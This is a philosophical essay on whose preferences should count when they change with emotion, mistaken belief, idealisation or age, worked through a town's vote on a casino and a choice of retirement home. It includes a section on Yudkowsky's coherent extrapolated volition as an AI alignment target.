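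Suppose someone picks one option the day before and the opposite one when the moment comes. Asking them in advance which choice to follow doesn't help much. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that the answer is itself a choice made from a distance, so it can't show whether choices made from a distance are the better guide. Some people think distance allows self-control, while others think one can appreciate a reward properly only when it is at hand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that nobody can resolve this by looking at choices alone.

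### When calm people get it wrong

Loewenstein describes a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather do without it, but most of them changed their minds once they were in pain during labour, including women who had given birth before. A hospital that always followed the calm preference would refuse these women pain relief.

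The same problem arises between people, since Loewenstein thinks we underrate other people's pain much as we underrate our own future pain. Suppose a town votes on hospice funding, and nearly all the voters are comfortable. If only calm preferences count, the patients' preferences are replaced by what they would want if they were comfortable too. Grief can be as hard to foresee. A man may calmly expect to want no fuss when his wife dies, then find that her funeral matters more to him than anything else that year.

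Anger is a more difficult case. Suppose Ben is furious to learn that the casino company bribed a surveyor to hide a flood risk. Two years later he is used to it and hardly minds. Everything he believed while he was angry was true, and his later calm may be only resignation. Sen and Williams note that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom. An aggregator who waited for such a person to calm down might record them as content.

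Hume could reply that Ben recognizes the wrong through his belief about the bribe, which he can keep without the anger. That is true, but people can stop paying attention to something they know, and anger keeps their attention on it. People also get angry at those who are innocent. To decide which angry preferences should count at full strength, the town would have to decide who has really been wronged, and the residents may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the casino.

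### Does strong feeling earn extra weight?

The town could compromise by blending Ana's two scores. If her excited score gets weight w and her calm score gets the rest, her blended score is 6w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 4w. Ben's and Cai's scores are −2 and −3, so the total is 4w − 3. The casino opens only if the excited score gets more than three-quarters of the weight. The town would still need a reason to choose one weight over another.

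If preferences are weighted by intensity, strong emotion gives a person more influence, sometimes far more. Loewenstein says that in an extreme state people will give up almost any amount of other things for a little of what they crave. Suppose that on an ordinary day Gil values keeping his flat at 100 and a dose of heroin at 1. When he is craving, he values the dose at 1,000 and the flat still at 100. His claim to the dose then outweighs the combined claims of nine neighbours who each value keeping their home at 100.

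The council might try to prevent this by rescaling everyone's numbers so that each person's strongest wish counts as 1. But then the craving lowers the value of Gil's flat from 1 to 0.1. He could lose a dispute about his housing that he would have won the day before, though his attachment to the flat hasn't changed.

Ignoring intensity altogether gives different bad results. If a night nurse has time either to treat one patient in agony or to make tea for two who would quite like some, counting each preference equally favours making the tea. Sen and Williams discuss an intermediate view, on which a thing matters only if somebody wants it, but how much it matters doesn't depend on how strongly they want it. The difficulty they see is that something could stay highly valuable while the desire for it shrank almost to nothing, and then become worthless the moment the desire disappeared.

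Measuring intensity by how people behave would also miss some preferences that are strong but calm, a possibility Hume noticed. If Ben's objection to gambling is a settled principle, he may show no agitation and still care more about that principle than Ana cares about her night out.

### Discarding choices made under malfunction

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to exclude some heated choices without preferring calm ones in general. In their account, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. A planner should respect such choices. Where a person's choices between two options conflict, the planner should leave the options unranked unless there is good evidence against one of the choices.

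They have in mind evidence that the person misread the options, perhaps because attention or memory failed or because the person forecast the consequences wrongly. One of their examples is the American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees nothing, and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody concludes that this visitor wanted to be hit. Another example is addiction. They argue that repeated drug use damages a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user meets cues associated with the drug. A planner should therefore set aside choices made around those cues and rely on choices made away from them.

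Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what the person is choosing, so chocolate when hungry and chocolate when full are different goods, and hunger alone doesn't disqualify a choice. This accounts for someone who wants chocolate only when hungry, but not for the Amsterdam workers whose hunger when they ordered affected what they ordered for later.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use the same snack experiment to attack the idea of recovering people's true preferences by removing their errors. They agree that the time at which someone orders is no good reason to order something different, but this doesn't show whether the apple or the chocolate bar is the correct choice. They accuse behavioural economists of imagining a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside each person's faulty psychological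 shell.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine someone with all of Joe's feelings but with perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control. This person knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but may still have no decisive reason to choose one over the other. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. Removing Joe's mistakes therefore may not reveal a hidden preference, because he may not have one.

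Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Their critics have also found ways to purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* avoids that odd psychology by basing purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on ideal reasoning inside the person. But a smoker who craves a cigarette and has resolved to quit could make his attitudes fit together by dropping either the craving or the resolution.

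Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of the criticism. She argues that if hidden preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may not reflect what people care about now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that wouldn't justify taking books away from someone who knows less. But she thinks Bernheim and Rangel avoid the objection, because they don't need a complete set of hidden preferences and can leave some options unranked.

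That is a good defence of their approach as a way of assessing one person's welfare, but the approach is less useful to a town that wants a total. If the town keeps both of Ana's scores, it knows only that hers lies between +2 and +6. The total then lies between −3 and +1, so the town can't tell whether the casino should open.

### Can anyone define malfunction neutrally?

The pedestrian's case is easy to judge. He wrongly believes the road is clear, and his other choices show that he wants to stay alive, so we can call this a mistake without a theory of the good life.

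Whether an addict's craving counts as a malfunction depends on what the system that produces it is supposed to predict. If it is supposed to predict pleasure, then it malfunctions when a person wants something more than they will enjoy it. By that test, many mountaineers' desire to climb would also be a malfunction, though some would say they don't climb for enjoyment. One could appeal to biological function instead, but as Loewenstein remarks, evolution selects for reproduction, not happiness, so a system can do what it evolved to do and still make a person miserable. One would also have to explain why a biological fault should make a person's wishes count for less, and the explanation would probably mention what is good for that person.

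People sometimes supply the standard for ranking their own preferences. Loewenstein describes phobics who know that the thing they fear is harmless, and a former heroin user who rushed out to buy the drug while knowing that it would be a disaster for him. In these cases, people make the same judgement about what would be best in hot and cold states, and only their behaviour differs. An observer who sides with the heroin user's judgement against his craving is applying the user's own standard rather than an outside ideal, though Goodin would still want a reason for ranking the judgement higher if the craving is stronger.

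Ana's case differs from all of these. She knows what a casino is, her brain is working normally, and she isn't acting against her own judgement. She may be wrong only about how long her enthusiasm will last, so the town could tell her how quickly such feelings fade and ask again. She might say she had forgotten that and lower her score to +3, which would bring the total to −2 and keep the casino shut for a reason she accepts. Or she might say she already knew, and that a few thrilling nights are what the town has been missing. If the council then uses next week's score, it is deciding that her calmer wishes deserve more respect, and she is entitled to ask why.

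## Should preferences based on mistakes be corrected, and how far?

Correcting Cai's false belief about burglaries is easier to justify than waiting for Ana to calm down. Cai opposes the casino partly to keep the streets safe, so the correction serves an aim Cai already has.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simpler example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands over box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. A helper can see this just by knowing where the diamond is and that Fred wants it.

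The helper still has to decide what to do about the mistake. Yudkowsky's options include advising Fred, letting him look inside the boxes, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. The town could tell Cai the facts and ask again, or change Cai's −3 to +1 in its records. Telling Cai seems safer, because Cai may have reasons for opposing the casino that the council hasn't guessed.

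### When the facts change the aim

Correction is harder to justify when a person wants something for its own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would fail because they are incompatible. She may want the marriage for its own sake. If she knew how it would go, she might stop wanting it, but the information would then have changed her aim rather than shown her a better way to achieve it.

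Many philosophers have replied that what is good for people is what they would want if they were fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of this view to two intuitions, that a person's good must have some connection with what moves that person and that our informed motives are better than our uninformed ones. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a near-consensus among those who explain well-being by desire that the desires that matter are hypothetical ones. Harsanyi's "true preferences" are hypothetical desires of this kind.

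In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt developed one version, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Without needing a therapist, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible, and finds out which desires survive. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, this information consists of the science of the person's own day, other facts that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Brandt called the process value-free because nobody tells the person what is worth wanting. Any desire that survives counts as rational, whatever its object.

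Suppose Ben hates gambling because his uncle lost his house at cards. To test this aversion by Brandt's method, Ben would spend some weeks picturing what usually happens to people who gamble, including those who lose £10 and go home. Brandt would call the aversion irrational if it faded and rational if it survived. Ana, when calm, scores the casino at +2, and Cai's corrected score is +1, so the casino opens only if Ben's score is above −3. His score is now −2, so the casino would still open if the exercise weakened his aversion. If it deepened his aversion to −4, the total would be −1 and the casino would not open.

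Adrian Piper objects in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that repeated exposure is conditioning rather than reasoning. A desire that fades under it may have been unhealthy, but Piper doesn't think this shows the desire was irrational. Another worry is that it could wear away all sorts of desires. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that "would actually" doesn't help, because the effect of a treatment nobody has undergone is still hypothetical.

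### An adviser who knows everything

Informed people also have different needs from uninformed ones. A LessWrong forum post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the times. A fully informed version of this person would already know the times and so wouldn't want to look them up. The philosopher James Griffin similarly observed that he might love caviar if he had an educated palate, but giving it to him now would do him no favour.

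Peter Railton's account avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. A+ is a version of a person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's circumstances and psychology, and no faults in reasoning about means. Railton holds that A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. For example, A+ may love caviar but still want A, who hasn't learned to like it, to have soup.

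This works only if A+ wishes A well. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that such an adviser might find A's ignorance pathetic and wish A ill. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, gave several reasons for calling the whole approach unworkable. One is that the adviser, having known perfection, might regard A's life much as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that A would be better off dead.

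Heathwood says that stipulating that the adviser wants only what is good for A would make the account circular, since it would explain what is good for A by reference to somebody who already wants it. Yudkowsky, commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, has a better reply to Sobel. He suspects that the adviser despairs because people are known to weigh losses about two to two and a half times as heavily as equal gains. This bias already makes preferences inconsistent, so any attempt to construct a coherent adviser would have to remove it. Without it, the adviser wouldn't see A's life as a terrible loss, and could recognise that modest improvements would delight A. This reply deals with the adviser's despair, but a perfectly consistent adviser could still feel contempt.

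### The same facts can produce different desires

Velleman objects to Brandt that a fact can be represented in many ways. One can put it in words, draw it as a graph or imagine it as a scene, and these may affect desire differently. Telling people to represent facts vividly doesn't tell them which representation to use.

Suppose one visitor in fifty will lose more at the casino than they can afford. Ben might imagine a crowd of fifty people, forty-nine of them enjoying themselves, or one family loading its furniture into a van. Both pictures are vivid and neither is false. If imagining the crowd moves his score to −1, the total is +2 and the casino opens. If imagining the family moves his score to −4, the total is −1 and the casino doesn't open. Ben could imagine both, but he would have to decide how long to spend on each.

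The order in which Ben learns things can matter too. If he first gets to know a bankrupt gambler, he may come to care so much about such people that the new jobs seem trivial. If he first spends a month with people the casino has hired, he may see the gambler as a sad exception. He ends up with the same facts either way, but his values may differ. Counting only the preferences he would reach by every route is cautious and fair to him, but it leaves his score somewhere between −4 and −1, and the town needs to know whether it is above or below −3.

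Sobel and Rosati (1995) doubt that anybody could have all the information. An adviser who compares two lives has to know what each is like for the person living it. Rosati describes the aim as lifting people out of their limited perspectives into a "bird's-eye perspective". But what a life is like depends partly on the person's character and concerns, and no one can have every character at once. Suppose Ana could become either a nun or a professional gambler. The nun's contentment may depend on never having been tempted to gamble, and roulette may seem silly after forty years of prayer. Someone who has lived one of these lives can no longer experience the other as a newcomer would.

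Sobel considers an adviser who lives the first life, forgets it, lives the second, and then gets all the memories back. He objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different standpoint may be quite unlike living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. He also objects that the process might drive the adviser mad. Requiring a sane adviser doesn't help much, because anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her might also go mad.

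The LessWrong post responds by proposing a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate several versions of Ana, developed along different paths from different starting times, and let them vote and trade. No version would need to live every life or forget anything. The post concedes that each member might misjudge lives it hasn't lived, and that if most paths lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad. It argues that the procedure only has to estimate what is good for Ana well enough to be useful, whereas philosophers like Railton were trying to say what her good consists in. That seems right, but someone still has to choose rules for selecting the members and aggregating their votes before Ana's preferences can enter the town's sum. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people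 don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between them.

### Information can move people without giving them a reason

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard questioned whether a fully informed person's reactions deserve any special authority. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he imagines that if he dwelt vividly on what goes on in other people's digestive systems, he might lose all desire to eat with others. An honest official who dwelt vividly on what a bribe could buy might take it. Neither person would be making a factual mistake, but it would be odd to conclude that the diner should eat alone or that the official should take the bribe.

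Yudkowsky gives a similar case in his reply to Sobel. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to treat this as a reason to give him any. He therefore rejects the assumption that living a life is always the best way to judge it. He would rather have an adviser judge possible future experiences by his present values, which may include caring about whether his future selves get what they want.

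This handles heroin well, but applied strictly it would also limit what people can learn from experience. Someone who has never cared for music might come to love it after a year of listening, and most of us would call that a discovery. Yet the listener and the addict both came to want something by experiencing it vividly. To trust one change and not the other, we need a view about which changes are improvements. That view needn't be moral, since it might be about health or what makes a life go well, but it goes beyond the facts that the person was missing.

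A more modest approach, which Harsanyi suggested, is to make only the corrections that the person would approve of. Yudkowsky recommends something similar for people dealing with each other, because our predictions are unreliable and we too readily interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we don't correct his preference. This limit doesn't settle the sweetheart case, since the woman might not believe any forecast about her marriage, but at least it doesn't require anyone to describe an ideal adviser.

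### Leaving people's basic desires alone

Heathwood thinks the usual reason for correcting desires was never very good. In his example, a person longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware of having developed a severe allergy to cherries. The person wants the pie for its own sake, which makes the desire what philosophers call intrinsic. Eating the pie would be bad for this person, which seems to show that only informed desires should count.

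Heathwood replies that something can be good in itself but bad once its effects are included. Suppose the desire for the pie has a strength of 5, and eating it would frustrate later desires, such as the desires to go for a hike and not feel sick, with a combined strength of 20. Eating the pie is worth 5 in itself and −15 overall. We can reach the sensible answer by adding these up, without changing any desire or guessing whether a fully informed person would stop wanting pie. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, agrees with him that the standard arguments for using idealised desires fail.

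On this view, the town can also deal with Cai's mistake without imagining Cai with different beliefs. Cai's wish to avoid burglaries is presumably intrinsic, while the part of Cai's opposition that depends on burglaries is only instrumental. If the town counts intrinsic desires and works out for itself how a casino would affect them, the mistake no longer affects the result.

But the distinction between the two sorts of desire doesn't always match what seems good for a person. Heathwood mentions a father who wants to see top grades on his son's report card. Getting them seems good for the father, even if he wants them only for the sake of something else. The view also depends heavily on later desires, since the next day's misery is what outweighs the pie. A town using the view would have to know how much those later desires count, and whether they count at all if the choice itself creates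 them. Nor would the view correct Ben's objection to gambling, because that objection is intrinsic.

### Would fully informed people agree?

Correcting mistakes can remove some disagreement. Cai changed sides after learning one fact, and many real disputes may be like that. But Ana and Ben still disagree, at +2 and −2, and neither has made a mistake that the council knows of.

Hume thought any aim could survive full information. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Heathwood's examples include people who torture kittens and a talented man, borrowed from John Rawls, whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. It is hard to see why full and vivid information must end such desires. A torturer may already have a vivid idea of what the kitten feels, and enjoy it. Heathwood reports a suspicion that people who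 expect information to remove these desires are tacitly assuming that it removes whatever isn't worth wanting.

The philosopher David Benatar is a harder case because his motives are not cruel. He argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that people should stop having children. Most of his critics accept the same facts about human life and know his arguments well, yet think he is badly wrong. More reflection might lead them to agree, but nobody has shown that it would.

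Adler (2016) explains in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that Michael Smith thinks there is a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would converge on wanting it done in the circumstances. Smith rejects the view that each person's reasons depend on what that person would want after reflection, because the desires a person starts with are arbitrary. Brandt was less sure that fully rational people would agree. He first suggested defining "morally wrong" as whatever a moral code supported by all of them would prohibit, but added that if they didn't all support the same code, it might be better to define the term by the code that "I" would support if fully rational. On that second definition, Ana could say that the casino is permissible and Ben that it is wrong, and both could be right, so the definition wouldn't help the council much.

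Adler asks what would follow if moral facts depended on a group of idealised advisers who disagreed. He avoids Arrow's impossibility result by letting both the advisers' rankings and the moral ranking leave some pairs of options unranked. He then requires, among other things, that the moral ranking follow unanimous preferences, treat advisers alike, and compare two options only by how the advisers rank those two. He reports that if there are at least three options and the advisers might hold any combination of rankings, only one rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, meets his conditions. Under this rule, if one adviser prefers the casino to the empty lot and another prefers the empty lot, the two options are unranked, so neither is morally better and they aren't equally good either.

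Such agreement becomes very fragile in a large group. If each adviser independently had a 1% chance of dissenting from an otherwise unanimous view, 100 advisers would all agree about 37% of the time, and 1,000 advisers about once in 23,000 times. Adler finds that narrower assumptions about how advisers might disagree allow other rules, including majority vote. But adding consistency across different sets of options and one further mild condition would again require unanimity. One can avoid this result by dropping some of the requirements, for example by letting the strength of the advisers' preferences count, though one would need a reason for that as well.

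Adler's advisers are also impartial by definition. He anticipates the objection that "impartial", "rational" and "well-informed" are already evaluative terms, and replies that they might still refer to ordinary psychological states, much as "water" turned out to refer to H₂O. He may be right, and that would help anyone who wants to explain morality in terms of psychology. But a resident who cares mainly about his own family would still need a reason why the town should replace his preferences with those of an impartial version of him.

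### Asking an AI to make the corrections

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed leaving this kind of correction to a superintelligent system, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. He later described the basic method as building an accurate model of how each person makes decisions, separating the person's values from their beliefs, and rerunning the model with the AI's better beliefs. He expects this to be difficult because an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

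Some of the corrections would go well beyond supplying facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The system looks into Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve, that he thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This correction goes much further than telling Fred about the diamond, but it still appeals to Fred's own beliefs about hatred.

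Yudkowsky has terms for three ways that extrapolating a person's wishes can go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. When the results are too chaotic, he thinks the system should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He also thinks it should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy all cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

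These are sensible precautions, but someone has to choose them before the system runs. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its choices would depend on how they had set it up. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, where only men could take part in the first vote on whether women could vote.

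Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, would start with everyone now alive. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because living people are an obvious group to agree on and could withdraw their support if designers ignored them. The system would still protect animals if most people's corrected selves cared about them, and might do so if only a minority cared strongly. Infants and isolated tribes can't withdraw support, but Arbital includes them because leaving them out would be unkind. A commenter lists rival starting points, such as every creature whose wishes a system could extrapolate, all humans who have ever lived, or people weighted by their present influence. The commenter doubts that any of them is obvious enough to settle the disagreement.

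Extrapolation needs a starting point too. Arbital concedes that phrases like "know more" seem value-laden. Yudkowsky proposes letting people's wishes govern the process, so that the system checks whether Fred wants a desire included before counting it. But this requires first choosing which Fred to consult. Today's Fred may want his religious convictions left alone, while a Fred who has studied for ten years may want them removed. Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* argues that our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. On this view, today's Fred has to decide whether the more educated Fred speaks for him, and he may decide badly.

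Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the designers must also say how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the system added up the strength of everyone's wishes, people in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much, on average, to outweigh the larger group, but he doesn't commit to this or any other formula. Arbital says that if wishes fail to cohere on some topics, the system should leave those topics alone, and that if they fail on every topic, the designers have probably chosen a silly method and should think again.

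Arbital also considers what to do if people's corrected wishes cohere around something horrible, for example if 90% of people would still happily own artificial beings as slaves. It suggests letting the corrected wishes of those who built the system veto the result. The system would then try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since people who think it fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others do the same to them. The argument is fairly good, but it is a moral one, because it excludes preferences on the grounds that they are selfish rather than mistaken.

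The best defence of the proposal is that people might accept the method before they know its results. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to find out. Ana and Ben might similarly agree to let the system decide about the casino, each expecting to win. If the system found that their corrected wishes conflicted too much, it would not act, and the lot would stay empty, as Ben wanted.

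## When a person's preferences change, which ones count?

Today, when calm, Ana scores the casino at +2. In ten years she will be tired of its noise and traffic, and will score it at −4. Suppose she already knows what the noise will be like but doesn't mind it yet. Then neither score depends on a mistake or a passing emotion, and the town still has to decide which to use.

### Wanting something for later and wanting it later

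What Ana wants now for a later time can differ from what she will want when that time comes. At noon she is hungry and wants lunch, which Hare called a now-for-now preference because it concerns the moment at which she has it. At noon she also wants to be in bed by nine, which is a now-for-then preference. At nine she will want to stay up and watch *Star Trek*, which is a then-for-then preference (the bedtime and the television come from Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*). By nine, her noon wish to be in bed has become what Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, calls a past-for-now preference.

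Hare thought we should always have an overriding preference for maximising the satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Ana's noon wish for an early night is a now-for-then preference, so it would have no weight of its own. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that this requirement can easily look ad hoc. It doesn't come from Ana's own preferences, since they include her wish for an early night.

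Some apparent conflicts between a person's present and future preferences aren't real. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, imagines ordering a huge dinner and already wanting dessert afterwards, though he will be too full to want any by then. If he wants dessert only on condition that he still wants it then, going without it frustrates no preference. Ideals don't usually come with this condition. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in one where he has become dishonest and lazy.

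### Brandt's objection

Heathwood (2006) reports in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that Brandt later decided no desire-based account of a person's good, his own included, could handle desires that change. In Heathwood's example, a man has wanted rock and roll at his 50th birthday party all his life, but the week before the party his preference changes permanently to easy listening. Decades of desire favour rock and roll, but playing it would give him something he no longer wants.

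The man has given the party different scores at different ages, so "as much satisfaction as possible over a life" is not a definite quantity until somebody decides which scores to use. Idealising his desires may not help, because, as Heathwood notes, a fully informed person could still change his mind about music.

Brandt came to favour maximising happiness instead of the satisfaction of desires. This avoids the problem of changing preferences, since a pleasure occurs at a definite time. But a town that followed him would be maximising its residents' happiness, not the satisfaction of their preferences.

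### One choice at three ages

Ida is 40 and must choose now where she will live from the age of 65. The table shows how strongly she wanted, wants and will want each home for those years. None of her preferences depends on her continuing to hold it, and we assume for now that her scores at 65 don't depend on where she moves.

| | At 25 | At 40 (now) | At 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House by the sea | 9 | 4 | 3 |
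| City flat | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Village cottage | 0 | 3 | 7 |

If only present preferences count, Ida should buy the city flat. This rule handles abandoned ambitions well. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who as a young man wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Hare asked the same about his boyhood wish to drive trains. Most people would probably say that these old desires give no reason to act on them.

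Present preferences are a worse guide when they are about to disappear. Heathwood describes someone who wants pushpin, a children's game, for one more day and will want poetry for the rest of his life. If he has to choose one of them permanently and follows today's preference, he will spend his life with a game he wants for only one more day.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that relying on present desires in this way encourages people to treat their future selves as less real. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, replies that reasons come from desires people actually have, so obliging Ida to serve a desire she doesn't yet have would disrespect her present reasons. MacIntosh also argues that a rational person's values shouldn't clash too badly over time, because people are usually most likely to get what they want if they keep wanting it. That may be true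 of values people revise deliberately, but Ida's liking for the city will just fade. Nagel and MacIntosh could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what prudence requires.

### Counting every age equally

Adding up each row gives the sea 16, the city 9 and the village 10, so Ida should move to the sea. Bricker also thinks that past, present and future preferences all matter, and would combine them into one "timeless" ranking. He describes a man who achieves every goal of his youth and looks back on them in old age with disgust. The life was a success by the young man's standards but a waste by the old man's. Bricker thinks an overall verdict has to use both. This seems right, because the life would have gone better if the old man had approved of it, and worse if the young man had also failed.

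In Ida's case, though, the sea wins only because of what she wanted at 25. Without that column it comes last, with 7 against the city's 8 and the village's 10. In an example from Rønnow-Rasmussen, Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the house where he and his sister grew up. She once strongly opposed the sale and now mildly favours it. If her old preference counts in proportion to its strength, Tom should keep the house for her sake, even though she would now like him to sell it.

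The total can also favour people who no longer exist. Rønnow-Rasmussen compares a world of living people who are getting the experiences they want with a world in which everyone has died but the things they wanted still exist. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, the empty world has the higher total.

### Counting a desire only while it lasts

Heathwood's reply to Brandt is concurrentism, the view that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person wants the thing and gets it at the same time. Ida should then choose the village, the man should have easy listening at his party, and the pushpin player should get poetry. (The theory Heathwood likes best also requires people to believe they are getting what they want.)

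Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives one case that supports concurrentism and one that challenges it. At 21, Gary longs to live in Japan. His company posts him there at 30, when he no longer cares either way. Living there doesn't seem to benefit him, as concurrentism implies. Helen takes up singing seriously at 50 and hopes that she sang well on karaoke nights at university, when she didn't care how she sounded. Choo thinks it is good for her if she did. Concurrentism implies that it isn't, because the singing and the wish are decades apart. Choo therefore counts desires about the past but excludes desires about the future that have lapsed by the time they are fulfilled.

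Desires a person no longer has are harder to dismiss when an illness has removed them. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) describes Rupina, who signs an instruction refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she develops Alzheimer's disease, even though she knows that people with dementia can be quite content. If she later has dementia and is content, concurrentism gives her earlier wish no weight. The paper uses her case to cast doubt on the idea that past desires affect a person's good.

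*Remaining True to Ourselves* argues instead that a person's current values ordinarily have authority because they are the latest revision of the earlier ones. But if Rupina can no longer understand her former values, she hasn't revised them, and they still help to define her interests. Ida has presumably revised her liking for the sea, so on this view she could ignore it. Treating the two women differently, however, requires a view about what makes a change of preference the person's own, and a record of what each woman wanted, and when, doesn't provide one.

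### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves at different times and has the present self choose by a weighted average of all their utilities. If the weights are a, b and c, each home's score is a times Ida's score at 25, plus b times her score at 40, plus c times her score at 65. Small changes in the weights can change the answer:

| Weights at 25, 40 and 65 | Sea | City | Village |
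|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

This flexibility lets Pettigrew count past preferences in some cases without counting them in all. He describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Nobody would think Roshni foolish for letting that hope decide a close choice. Past selves can make sacrifices too. If Ida went without holidays throughout her twenties to save for a house by the sea, and is now about to spend those savings, her younger self seems to have some claim on how she spends them.

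A case from Parfit and James Griffin tests such claims. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always been proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brandt held that past desires don't count, but suggested that Bill should ignore his new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that this leaves Bill with no preferences to act on. Pettigrew thinks Bill hasn't really changed his values and is only tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on the way home, and also asks for a priest. Her values have changed, so he thinks she may call one. This is plausible, but it requires someone to judge whether a dying person's wish reflects their values before giving it any weight.

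Pettigrew doesn't claim that rationality fixes the weights. He finds few constraints on them, and says that those he does find are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. His main suggestion is to give more weight to selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs and values, an idea he takes from Parfit. Applied to Ida, it would reduce the say of the woman who will live in the house, because she will have changed so much. (Whether people may also care less about a benefit just because it is distant is a separate dispute.)

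### When the choice changes the preference

So far, Ida has had the same preferences at 65 wherever she moves, but a person's later preferences often depend on what they choose. Bykvist gives the example of a man who, if he marries, will develop exacting ideas about marriage and wish he were single, but who will wish he were married if he stays single. In Bykvist's numbers for this sort of case, the man rates marriage at −2 and single life at 0 if he marries, and marriage at 8 and single life at 6 if he doesn't.

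Bykvist proposes that each possible self should judge only the life it leads. The married self rates his life −2 and the single self rates his 6, so staying single is better. An advantage of this proposal is that a self who will never exist gets no say over the life of one who will.

Bykvist's rule can also overrule a preference a person would have either way. Suppose Ida would score the sea 0 and the city −2 if she lived by the sea, and the sea 8 and the city 6 if she lived in the city. She would prefer the sea in both cases, but the rule favours the city by 6 to 0. Bykvist accepts this kind of result because Ida would be indifferent to her life by the sea and would like her life in the city. One could reply that the city has only made her easier to please. Bykvist assumes that all the preferences are already rational and autonomous, and doesn't claim to have dealt with the creation of new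 preferences or with conflicts over time.

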